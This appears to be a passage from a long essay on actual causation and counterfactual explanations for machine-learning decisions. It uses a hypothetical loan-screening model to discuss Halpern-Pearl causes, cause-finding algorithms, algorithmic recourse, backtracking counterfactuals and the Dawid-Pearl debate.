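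In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported such "self-repair" in several families of models and on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to a few artificial tasks. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and sometimes they restored more than the researchers had removed.

Mueller writes that simple ablation finds the main component in a case of preemption and misses the backup, but in the example of Suzy and Billy, it misses Suzy's throw too. Incomplete repair helps to explain the disagreement. If turning M off lowers D by 1.26 and the backup restores 0.90, the auditor measures an effect of 0.36, so she finds M but greatly underestimates its contribution. If the backup restores everything, she measures 0 and misses M. Holding B at its original value gives 1.26 in both cases. The amount of repair varies between prompts, so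 she would have to check it on the applicant's own form.

Mueller suggests several remedies:

- Remove combinations of components. Testing them all is impossible for any realistic network. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10^43 possible sets.
- Search greedily, adding one component at a time. This is affordable, but a search that begins with the component that has the largest effect has nowhere to begin if every single effect is zero.
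- Test in both directions, by switching a component off where it is active and switching it on where it is inactive. Mueller credits Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda with a version of this for pairs of prompts.
- Use more varied inputs. A component that responds to geography and one that responds to politics may be interchangeable on questions about countries but not on other questions.

The two-way test would work for the second applicant. The auditor starts with a full-time form with no default, which the model approves. She changes only "full-time" to "part-time" and gets a denial. She then goes back to the approved form, adds only the default, and gets a denial again. Each fact is therefore enough for a denial, and the same comparison makes each one a cause under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions.

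### Dependence along a chain

Mueller also warns that when one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, the first doesn't always cause the third. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused his survival. But the boulder didn't cause his survival, since he would have lived if it had never moved.

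Something similar can happen inside a network. Suppose component P switches on Q and R. Q adds 0.5 to D, R subtracts 0.5, and everything else on the form adds 0.2. D is 0.2, so the model denies the loan. Without Q, D would be −0.3 and the model would approve it, so the denial depends on Q, and Q depends on P. But turning P off removes both effects and leaves D at 0.2, so the model still denies the loan. A researcher who drew an arrow from P to Q and another from Q to the denial might wrongly infer that the denial depended on P.

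The Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't always agree with the but-for test about such chains. If the auditor turns P off and holds R at its actual value, D falls to −0.3, so P counts as an actual cause of the denial. The boulder doesn't count as a cause of the hiker's survival, at least in a model with only the boulder, the ducking and the survival, because without a boulder the hiker lives whether he ducks or not. Calling P a cause is defensible, since P did contribute to the denial through Q, but it doesn't mean that the model would have approved the loan without P.

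According to Halpern, dependence does carry along a chain from A through B to C if A can bring about every possible value of B and every causal path from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many other neurons influence B and many paths go around it. Every path does pass through the full set of activations at a layer, but that set is too large to interpret.

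If researchers therefore include only the components that affect the output in a circuit, they may lose the steps that explain how the network built an intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller reran their search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the next token. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, which fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The new circuit also included features for a citation format that was common in the data, so keeping every local dependence has a drawback too. The example covers only one feature in one small model, and Mueller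 assigned the labels by hand.

### Algorithms that find every cause

An auditor who reports one cause may be hiding others, so a complete list would be useful, but the number of combinations makes one difficult to produce. Each variable can be part of the cause, part of the contingency, or left to follow its usual function, so n variables allow up to 3^n combinations of roles. The limit is about 2.3 × 10^13 for 28 variables and about 5 × 10^47 for a form with 100 editable words.

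Woydt and colleagues present an algorithm called TrAC, which works backwards from the outcome that didn't happen:

1. Compute every joint setting of the variables that is compatible with the other outcome, such as "approve".
2. Generate sets of variables to intervene on. Start from the outcome and repeatedly either keep a variable or replace it with its direct causes.
3. Split each set into a candidate cause and a contingency in every possible way. Check whether one of the compatible settings has this unit's exogenous values and the actual values of the contingency.
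4. Discard any candidate that contains a smaller successful one.

They prove that this returns all the actual causes and nothing else. For Suzy and Billy it returns two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle, each with the contingency that Billy's rock didn't hit. The third step needs no search over alternative values, which is the main advance over earlier methods. But the method needs a lot of memory, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of settings to store. On a machine with 32 gigabytes, it ran all 390 test problems, which had 3 to 15 variables, but ran out of memory on problems with 16. The test problems were random networks of AND and OR gates, so they don't show how the method would perform on a trained model.

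*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses trained networks. The variables are yes-or-no input features connected by a structural causal model, and the network computes a score from them. The algorithm sets a candidate cause to its alternative values and leaves the role of every other feature undecided. It then computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's score whatever those roles are. The candidate fails if the whole range gives the original outcome and passes if none of it does. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one undecided feature and computes a new range for each role that feature could have.

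In one of their examples, a bank's network rates an applicant as high risk when the score is at least 0.5. Changing whether she has a guarantor gives a range from 0.35 to 0.83, which is inconclusive. The algorithm then considers another feature, whether the bank has unsecured exposure, first following its usual function and then held at its actual value. Both ranges lie entirely above 0.5, so the missing guarantor was not a cause by itself. Ruling out many combinations at once in this way saves a lot of time as the number of features grows:

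| Features | Median time, new algorithm | Median time, checking every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 20 | 5.8 seconds | 92 seconds |
| 28 | 34.5 seconds | over the 180-second limit |
| 30 | 122 seconds, with a third of runs over the limit | over the limit |

At 34 features, every run exceeded the limit. Network size mattered much less. With 10 features, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the time. These networks are still tiny compared with a language model, and a prompt has far more than 30 words someone might want to change.

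Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% found more than one cause and nearly 30% found at least 15, so a complete list of causes can be too long to serve as an explanation. 18.3% of these runs found none, meaning that no permitted change moved the score by more than 0.3.

Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to food assistance in the United States. They trained a network on official data to flag households whose benefits may contain an error, and took the relations between 20 features from the federal regulations. The network flagged 11 distinct household profiles. The median profile had 23 causes, about a third of which were single facts. When the researchers treated the features as independent, the median rose to 50. Of the causes found under that assumption, 14.9% were spurious, because the household would still have been flagged once the dependent features had adjusted. The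 network was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%). This limits its value for targeting reviews, but its incorrect decisions still have causes that can be explained.

Probably no method avoids the exponential growth in general. Woydt and colleagues place the problem of checking one candidate in a complexity class called D₁ᴾ, while Strobel and colleagues place it in the harder class D₂ᴾ. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for either class. The form of the definition favours D₁ᴾ. AC2 requires that a suitable contingency exists, AC3 requires that none exists for any smaller set, and we can test any proposed contingency by running the model once. D₁ᴾ consists of problems with these two parts.

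### Disputes about the definition

The verdict depends on the assumed causal relations between the variables as well as on which variables are chosen. In a second example from Strobel and colleagues, the bank's network gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who has a guarantor but no high income. Her lack of a high income is a cause by itself under the assumed causal relations, but if the features are independent, it is a cause only in combination with high expenses or with unsecured exposure. The first verdict deserves some suspicion, because high income tends to raise expenses in the bank's model, but the equation for this applicant reverses the effect, so that a higher income would have lowered her expenses. Her measured features are consistent with that equation but don't establish it.

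Another objection is that two cases can have the same equations but call for different verdicts. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has no past default or has a guarantor, and one applicant meets both conditions. Formally, this is the same as the denial with two sufficient reasons, so the two conditions are jointly the cause of the approval. But many people would say the guarantor contributed nothing, because there was no default to make up for.

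Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have proposed ranking situations by how normal they are and counting an alternative for AC2 only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Defaults are unusual, so an alternative in which this applicant has a default and no guarantor doesn't count, and the guarantor is no longer part of a cause. The denied applicant's alternative, full-time work and no default, is more normal than her actual situation, so the pair remains the cause.

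This matches common judgements better, but somebody has to supply the ranking. "Normal" can mean frequent or following a rule, and the two may conflict. If most of the bank's applicants are students with part-time jobs, full-time work isn't obviously the more normal alternative. An auditor who uses such a ranking should publish it with the verdict.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to testing definitions against intuitions about examples, which he considers often subjective. He starts instead from the purpose of claims about actual causes, which he takes to be communicating and learning a causal model. He generalises counterfactual dependence, shows its role in discovering causal relations, and combines it with a notion of when one model simplifies another. The resulting definition covers both deterministic models and the nondeterministic ones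 he uses for language models, and it gives almost the same results as a definition he proposed earlier. This gives the auditor a reason, independent of her own intuitions about examples, to prefer one definition. She still has to choose a model, because the definition applies to causes within a model.

Halpern and Pass keep the main idea of the Halpern-Pearl definition but don't require a structural causal model. Roughly, A caused B if both are true and there is another true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. A must also satisfy a minimality condition. For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock didn't hit". Their definition works with any theory of what counterfactuals mean, including Lewis's closest worlds and theories that reason backwards from a supposition to its causes. Halpern and Pass prove that it agrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition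 when the statements are restricted to those the Halpern-Pearl definition can handle.

In the original definition, a cause has to be a list of facts joined by "and". The general version also allows "or", so an auditor can ask whether the second applicant was denied because her form listed part-time work or a past default. It allows causes that involve beliefs too. However, the result now depends on which statements may serve as C. Suppose C may be "the form has both problems or neither", which is true of the second applicant. If C holds, a form without "part-time" must also lack the default, so "part-time" by itself would meet the condition it failed before. Halpern and Pass therefore define causes relative to a chosen language.

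### What the listener already knows

A cause isn't always an explanation. Halpern and Pass take an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which somebody asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. His years of work in asbestos manufacturing may be the cause, but they explain nothing to a person who already knew about his job.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation represents the listener's knowledge as the set of units she still considers possible. Roughly, a fact explains an outcome to her if

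- in every one of these units where the fact and the outcome both hold, the fact is at least part of an actual cause,
- making the fact true would produce the outcome in all of these units,
- no smaller set of facts would do, and
- she can't already be certain of the fact.

Suppose the second applicant knows that she wrote "part-time" but not that a credit agency has reported a default. The default meets all four conditions, so it explains the denial to her. "Part-time" doesn't, because she already knew it. For a clerk who entered the default and never saw the employment line, "part-time" is the explanation. The pair of facts caused the denial, but the applicant and the clerk can each get a correct explanation that mentions only one of them.

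Such an explanation can still mislead the applicant. If she hears only about the default and gets the credit agency to remove it, the model will deny her again for working part-time. To plan a new application, she needs to know that approval would have required both lines to be different.

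## Is changing the input the same as changing the person it describes?

If a credit agency corrects a mistaken default, one line of the form changes. Moving from part-time to full-time work changes more lines, because people who work longer hours usually earn more and may save more, and the bank asks about income and savings.

Changing the form to say "full-time" is different from supposing that the applicant had worked full-time. Anyone who can run the model can edit the text and see how the output changes. But working full-time is an intervention on the applicant's life, which would change several lines of the form. To work out its effect on the output, the auditor also needs a causal model of work, income and savings, which she can't get from the bank's software.

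A simpler lending model makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose it is deterministic and computes a score from the form, with income and savings in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.5 × weekly hours + income + 2 × savings

The model approves the loan if the score is at least 80. The form also has a field for years of experience, which isn't used in the score. One applicant works 20 hours a week, has 10 years of experience, earns $28,000 and has $12,000 in savings. Her score is 10 + 28 + 24 = 62, so the model denies the loan. If 40 hours had been entered on the form and nothing else had changed, her score would have been 72, and the model would still have denied the loan.

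### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that leads to a different output. If x is the actual input, f the model and y′ the desired score, they look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

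The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the actual input. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly and raise λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot between people. This distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to read.

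Suppose the MADs are 10 hours, 5 years, $10,000 of income and $4,000 of savings. The applicant is 18 points short and could make up the difference with $18,000 more income (1.8 MADs), $9,000 more savings (2.25 MADs) or 36 more hours (3.6 MADs). The nearest approved form differs from hers only in income, so the explanation is that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been $46,000.

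This is a correct unit-level counterfactual about the model, and the auditor can check it by running the form through the model. It doesn't show that the other lines had no influence. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what input would have given each student an average prediction. For the two Black students among their five examples, the nearest such input had a higher exam score and listed the student's race as white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The explanations for the white students didn't change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to those predictions.

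The explanation also depends on the distance measure. With an unweighted squared distance, one student needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the same student could keep the 2.7 but needed a higher exam score.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out any causal model of the world. They point out that people can use counterfactual explanations to look for mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one entry needn't affect the others. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, "had the form said $46,000" is the right supposition. They also argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public.

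### Does a nearest input give causal understanding?

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, tests these explanations against Woodward's interventionist account of causation. Income counts as a cause in the example because changing it alone can alter the output. If the nearest input differs in several lines, Baron treats those lines as a single variable, which counts as a cause because changing it alters the output. He concludes that a nearest-input explanation always gives some causal information about the model.

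However, the search for the nearest input may leave causes out. Hours and savings also pass Woodward's test, since the model would approve a form with 56 hours or with $21,000 in savings. Neither appears in the explanation because a smaller change to income also reverses the decision. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this by choosing a distance measure that puts every change of race further away than any change to another line of the form. Race would then never appear in an explanation as long as some other change could reverse the decision. An applicant who wants to contest the denial needs to know that the list of causes is complete, which the search can't guarantee.

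Baron proposes giving people two lists. One contains every input that caused the output, alone or together with others, and helps them understand or contest the decision. The other contains nearby, achievable changes and helps them plan a new application. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that the first list can be computed in practice. Six inputs form 63 possible groups, but 30 form more than a billion, and the inputs in each group can take many possible values.

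The first list also needs a stricter definition. Baron counts an input as part of a cause if it isn't a cause alone but is one in combination with others. Experience would then be part of a cause of the applicant's denial, even though the model ignores it, because changing experience and income together reverses the denial. A minimality condition like the one in the Halpern-Pearl definition would exclude experience, since changing income alone is enough.

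Baron's argument is about what happens inside the model. He explicitly sets aside the causal relations between the facts that the inputs describe, and the second list requires those relations.

### What would have happened to the applicant

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a nearest input tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They describe the person with a structural causal model and apply the classifier to the result. Their worked example has four variables. The first two have no causes in the model, the third depends on the first two, and the fourth depends on the third. With hours, experience, income and savings in these roles, and invented numbers, the equations are

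income = hours + 0.5 × experience + u₃

savings = 0.3 × income + u₄

The exogenous terms u₃ and u₄ stand for everything else that affects this person's income and savings. To find out what would have happened if she had worked 40 hours, we go through abduction, action and prediction:

1. Recover the exogenous terms by subtraction: u₃ = 28 − (20 + 5) = 3 and u₄ = 12 − 8.4 = 3.6.
2. Set hours to 40 and leave experience at 10.
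3. Recompute what depends on hours. Income becomes 40 + 5 + 3 = 48, and savings become 14.4 + 3.6 = 18.
4. Apply the classifier: 20 + 48 + 36 = 104, so the model approves the loan.

The model would therefore still have denied her if only the hours on her form were changed to 40, but would have approved her if she had actually worked 40 hours. The 3 in the first step means she earns $3,000 more than the equation predicts from her hours and experience. Keeping the 3 makes the result a claim about her rather than an average worker.

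The two kinds of change also lead to different advice. The table shows how much she would need to increase each variable if she changed only that one, with the increase in MADs in brackets.

| Variable | If nothing else changes | If the effects carry through |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 36 (3.6) | 8.6 (0.86) |
| Experience | no increase is enough | 22.5 years (4.5) |
| Income | $18,000 (1.8) | $11,250 (1.13) |
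| Savings | $9,000 (2.25) | $9,000 (2.25) |

The recommendation based on the nearest input is to earn $18,000 more, whereas the one based on the causal model is to work about nine more hours a week. Each extra hour adds 0.5 to the score directly, 1 through income and 0.6 through savings. Changing only the experience entered on the form has no effect on the score, but actually gaining experience does, because it leads to a higher income.

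Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a nearest input produces the person it describes only if the changed variables do not affect other variables. Here, the side effects are helpful, so the nearest input overstates the change needed. Side effects can also make the advice fail. In one of their examples, farmers move a rice paddy to a higher altitude to improve the yield, but the higher site is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

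The type of intervention matters too. Suppose the applicant's family gives her $4,000 and she works five more hours a week. If we treat the gift as fixing her savings at $16,000, the extra income adds nothing to them, and her score is 12.5 + 33 + 32 = 77.5. But she would presumably still save 30% of her income. Karimi and colleagues represent this with an additive intervention, which adds the gift and keeps the equation for savings. Her savings are then $17,500 and her score is 80.5, which is enough for approval.

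Karimi and colleagues suggest calling nearest-input explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", because such explanations ignore the causal structure of the world. That is a fair objection to advice based on them, but "had the form listed $46,000" is still a counterfactual about the model.

### When the equations are only estimates

The calculation assumes that the equations are correct, that the exogenous terms can be recovered from the data, and that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. These assumptions are much easier to defend for a program than for a person's finances.

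Suppose people who work longer hours also tend to be in better-paid occupations, and the causal model leaves occupation out. A regression might estimate that each extra weekly hour adds $1,000 to annual income when it actually adds $600. If the applicant follows the advice and works 29 hours a week, her income rises to $33,400 and her savings to about $13,600. Her score is about 75, and the loan model denies her again because she would have needed to work 33 hours.

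Her data can't reveal this mistake. With the correct effect, u₃ is 28 − (12 + 5) = 11 instead of 3. Both equations fit her income exactly, because the subtraction assigns whatever the equation doesn't explain to u₃. The auditor needs outside evidence about what happens when people change their hours. Without it, the auditor could repeat the calculation for a range of plausible effects and report bounds, as she did when part of the model's state was missing.

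In a demonstration on German credit data, Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man whom the classifier rated as risky, the nearest-input method suggested waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people with negative decisions, the nearest-input advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one classifier and 65% more with another. These figures assume that the fitted equations are correct. If they are, the best causal advice can never require more effort than nearest-input advice, so the experiment measures how much effort it saves but doesn't test whether the advice would work.

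### Unequal effort in mortgage lending

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) uses both kinds of calculation to compare how hard it is for different applicants to reverse a denial. It defines effort as the lowest total cost of the changes that would lead to approval. One calculation treats the features as independent, and the other lets additive changes to some features affect others through a causal model.

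For logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, the two versions have simple formulas:

independent effort = g / ‖W^(−1/2) w‖

causal effort = g / ‖W^(−1/2) Pᵀ w‖

Here g is the applicant's distance from the threshold, w contains the classifier's weights, W contains the costs of changing each feature, and P contains the total effect of each change on every feature. The formulas hold if the resulting changes are feasible.

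Only g differs between applicants, so the causal model changes everyone's effort by the same factor. In the loan example, the applicant's effort, measured in MADs, halves from 1.31 to 0.65, as it would for anyone else that model denied. If women need 20% more effort than men on average without the causal model, they also need 20% more with it. The causal model therefore affects what an applicant should do, but with this kind of classifier it doesn't affect which group needs more effort.

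Using 9,195 American mortgages from 2018, Fang and colleagues found that rejected women needed more effort to be approved than rejected men, even when the classifier met standard fairness criteria, which depend only on the decisions and their accuracy. Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training reduced the gap by more than 50% with the independent version and by more than 90% with the causal one. The causal version reduced predictive performance more and raised expected losses. They accept that a gap in effort isn't proof of unfair treatment, since one group may be further from the threshold for reasons related to repayment.

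The data contain only loans that lenders had granted, so the "rejected" applicants are borrowers whom the researchers' own classifier rated as high-risk. The researchers also learned the causal structure from data, with some prior knowledge about the direction of its arrows. The study therefore supports claims about effort under this classifier and causal model, but it can't show whether people who followed the advice would have got a mortgage.

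### What would have had to be different?

Some questions start from the output, as when the applicant asks what would have had to be different for the model to approve her loan. To answer her, we have to reason backwards from the approval to circumstances that could have produced it. Intervening on the output doesn't help, because it only replaces "deny" with "approve" and leaves her hours, income and savings as they were.

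This is a backtracking counterfactual, the kind of reasoning Balke and Pearl rejected in the example of the two prison guards. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give it a formal definition within structural causal models. Unlike an intervention, a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the functions and lets the exogenous values change from u to u*. It requires a distribution P_B(u* | u), which typically gives more weight to values close to the actual ones. Given evidence e and the supposition X = x′, the probability that Y would have been y is proportional to

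Σ over u, u* of P(u) · P_B(u* | u) · 1[u fits e] · 1[X(u*) = x′] · 1[Y(u*) = y]

The calculation first updates the probabilities of u and u* together, using both the evidence and the supposition. It then sums over u and uses the remaining distribution over u* to predict Y.

Suppose we ask whether the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $38,000. Her savings would have been $15,000 regardless of why her income was higher, but the hours she worked would depend on the reason.

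| Reading | Hours | u₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on income | 20 | 3 | 78 | deny |
| Backtracking, only u₃ changes | 20 | 13 | 78 | deny |
| Backtracking, only hours change | 30 | 3 | 83 | approve |
| Backtracking, both change equally | 25 | 8 | 80.5 | approve |

To get a single probability, we have to specify how easily each factor could have been different. Suppose P_B gives hours and u₃ independent normal distributions around their actual values, each with a standard deviation of 5, and keeps experience and u₄ fixed. The probability of approval is then about 0.61. It approaches 1 if u₃ could hardly have been different, and 0 if her hours could hardly have been different. The auditor has to choose P_B, because the applicant's data don't determine it.

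Supposing that the form said "full-time" is ambiguous in the same way. On the interventional reading, only the word on the form changes. On the backtracking reading, either she worked full-time or somebody made a typing mistake, and the first explanation may be much more plausible. If the model of the world doesn't allow typing mistakes, backtracking can't describe a part-time worker whose form says "full-time". Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such cases require an intervention.

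They think the two readings suit different tasks, and quote Woodward's view that backtracking is appropriate for diagnosis and for asking how the past would have had to differ. They also cite experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposition than when asked about its effects. On this division, backtracking suits the applicant's question about what would have led to an approval, while asking whether the word "part-time" caused the denial requires an intervention.

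Halpern and Pass can allow or forbid backtracking in their definition of causation by choosing which facts to hold fixed. For instance, if the auditor holds the applicant's hours at 20, she can't attribute a higher income to longer hours. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) searches for small changes to the exogenous variables that make the supposition true, without changing any function in the causal model.

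Backtracking can't establish what caused what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three models with two variables, X and Y, that always have the same value. In one, Y copies X; in another, X copies Y; in the third, both copy a background factor. In all three, backtracking implies that Y would have been different if X had been. So an applicant who suspects that the model penalised her for working part-time, and not for the lower income that came with it, needs an intervention that changes the employment line and holds the income line fixed.

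## Do the philosophical objections to unit-level counterfactuals apply to a machine?

The applicant's question assumes that there is a fact about what the model would have output for a form it never received. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such claims mean anything, but they usually had patients or coins in mind. A program is different because an operator can copy it, record its random numbers and run it again with the same ones. An objection that succeeds for patients may therefore fail for a loan screener that runs at temperature 0 or logs its random draws, but still succeed for one that samples without logging them.

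### Two outcomes that nobody sees together

The best-known critic is the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that we can never observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they did not receive, yet our conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that we can't check.

The difficulty is with the joint distribution of the two outcomes. A trial of aspirin shows how long headaches last with and without the drug, but not which durations belong together in one person. Dawid (2020) points out in the lecture slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* that a trial can estimate the average difference between the two durations but not their average ratio. Suppose headaches last 2 or 4 hours without aspirin and 1 or 2 hours with it, each with probability one half. The average difference is 1.5 hours however we pair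 the durations. But the average ratio of the duration with aspirin to the duration without it is 0.5 if the same people have the longer headaches in both cases, and 0.625 if the people with the longer headaches without aspirin have the shorter ones with it.

Dawid calls these paired outcomes metaphysical. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that their joint distribution is metaphysical, but not the distribution of each outcome alone, because an experiment can disprove claims about it.

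Dawid also separates the effects of causes from the causes of effects. "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" is about the effects of a cause. He thinks we can answer it without counterfactuals, by predicting the headache under each decision and choosing the decision with the better predicted outcome. "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" is about the cause of an effect. Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to this second question, but warns that the answer may stay ambiguous even when no statistical uncertainty is left.

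The applicant can ask whether writing "full-time" would help her next application. This question is about the effects of a cause, and we can answer it from the approval rates of 0.30 and 0.60. She can also ask whether the model denied her because she wrote "part-time", which is a question about the cause of an effect.

### Pearl's reply

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, a comment published with Dawid's article, Pearl (2000) argues that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Nobody can send two different currents through the same resistor at once, but physicists can still test the law.

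Pearl also thinks Dawid's warning defeats itself. A false assumption does no harm if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences, and if the conclusion does have consequences, we can use them to test the assumption. For the second aspirin question, he suggests giving people aspirin for several headaches to see whether those it seemed to help once are more likely than average to benefit the next time. The test assumes that a person's characteristics don't change between headaches, which Pearl considers testable in principle.

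Pearl distinguishes two kinds of empiricist. A pragmatic empiricist requires questions to be testable but allows any theory that helps to answer them. A dogmatic empiricist also requires every term in the theory to be observable, which Pearl compares to banning division so that nobody divides by zero.

For a screener run at temperature 0, the disagreement largely disappears. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) accept that we can know both outcomes in advance if a system is fully deterministic and we understand it completely. They call such cases "very special and atypical", but a network with known weights and a complete input is one of them.

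Logged draws also make the joint distribution of the two answers observable. An operator can take 10,000 logged draws, run both forms with each draw, and count the pairs of answers. About 3,000 draws lead to a denial of only the part-time form under the threshold rule, compared with about 6,000 under the altered rule from earlier. The operator can therefore distinguish the two rules by replaying logged draws, which isn't possible in experiments with fresh draws.

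Without logs, Dawid's objection is much stronger. Pearl's repeated test fails for the loan screener because the screener makes a new draw each time. Whichever rule the sampler follows, 60% of the applicants denied with "part-time" would be approved if they resubmitted with "full-time", so the test cannot narrow the range from 0.43 to 0.86. It could work for a hidden state that persists, such as a model version, but not for a draw that the software has discarded.

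### Decisions about patients

The dispute resumed when Scott Mueller and Pearl proposed using counterfactuals to choose treatments. As Dawid and Senn describe the proposal, a doctor should consider the probability that a patient would recover only if treated (benefit) and the probability that he would recover only if untreated (harm).

In one example, 49% of men recover with treatment and 21% without. These figures alone allow any probability of harm from 0 to 0.21. Mueller and Pearl narrow the range with records of men who chose for themselves. In the example, the combined data imply:

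| What the man would choose | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 70% | 70% | none |
| No treatment | 30% | none | 70% |

The probability of benefit is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The trial alone was compatible with a treatment that harms nobody, so this result supports one of Pearl's replies to Dawid, that experimental and non-experimental data together can refute monotonicity.

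Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit and doesn't know what a particular man would choose. The probability of benefit, 0.49, is less than three times the probability of harm, 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so she withholds the treatment. If every doctor did this, only 21% of the men would recover instead of 49%, which Dawid and Senn find hard to regard as ethical. They would rather ask each man what he wants. In this example, 70% of the men recover if each gets his choice.

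Dawid and Senn assume that the aim is to maximise recoveries. Someone who thinks it is worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one might accept fewer recoveries, and needs the counterfactual probabilities to make that choice. Dawid and Senn also doubt that the data would be good enough, because people in trials often differ from people in medical records and from the patient being treated.

In 2024, Benedikt Höltgen and Robert Williamson also argued for causal inference without counterfactuals. They treat it as predicting outcomes in a finite population under each treatment, so that the predictions and their assumptions can be tested. For the loan screener, this would mean predicting how many of the next 1,000 forms the model will deny with each wording.

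None of this settles a complaint about a past decision, because an applicant who wants compensation isn't choosing between treatments. The records that help with patients don't help here. Nothing connects the word on a form with the sampler's draw, so the denial rates in the archive are the same as in an experiment and don't narrow the range.

### Fatalism and the random seed

Dawid also objects to paired outcomes because they are supposed to exist before anybody chooses a treatment, an assumption he calls fatalistic. On his account, chance can affect a patient's response even after the treatment has begun. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says he doesn't regard the future as determined, particularly when his own actions may affect it.

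Pearl includes in the unit u every condition that could affect a person's reaction, both before and after the treatment, so the pair of outcomes follows from the function y = f(x, u). He admits that a fixed pair of outcomes would look "horridly fatalistic" if a unit were just a person's identity, as though each person were doomed to react in a certain way.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, considers this reply inadequate. He notes that Pearl has elsewhere allowed the same variable to stand either for a person's name or for the person's relevant characteristics. A name is only a label, so it can't explain a response the way real properties of the person might. If we can't say what a background variable stands for, adding it to a model doesn't show that the response was fixed.

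The state of a random number generator is a real property of the system, a set of numbers in the computer's memory. Together with the code and the weights, it determines the answer to every possible form. For ordinary software, then, each unit has a fixed response to each treatment. This is true even if nobody records the seed, because an unlogged generator also has a definite state. Recording the seed lets an auditor find out what the responses were.

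This kind of fatalism is fairly harmless because the unit is one run of the program, not the applicant. At temperature 0, the same form always gets the same answer, but only because the screener's rule doesn't involve chance.

The draw must also be independent of the change. Suppose the software computes its seed from the text of the form, so that identical forms always get identical answers. Changing "part-time" to "full-time" then changes both the seed and the draw. An auditor who replays the old draw with the new word will get the wrong counterfactual. She has to compute the new seed from the edited form, just as she would repeat a document search that depends on the form.

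### Would, would not, or neither?

If some events are genuinely random, there may be no fact about how they would have turned out. Philosophers often discuss a coin that nobody tossed. Robert Stalnaker holds that either it would have landed heads if somebody had tossed it, or it would not have. In symbols, with □→ for "if it had been the case that ..., it would have been the case that ...", he accepts

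(A □→ C) or (A □→ not C)

for any possible A. Philosophers call this conditional excluded middle. On Stalnaker's account, we evaluate a counterfactual in a single closest world. When several worlds are equally close, we can choose any of them, and "heads" is true on some choices and false on others. This makes it indeterminate whether the coin would have landed heads. But on every choice, either "heads" or "not heads" is true, so the whole disjunction is true.

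David Lewis disagrees. He counts "the coin would have landed heads" as true only if it lands heads in all the closest worlds, so if it lands heads in some and tails in others, both counterfactuals are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis thought these worlds were real places, but most philosophers today prefer to use possible worlds without believing that.

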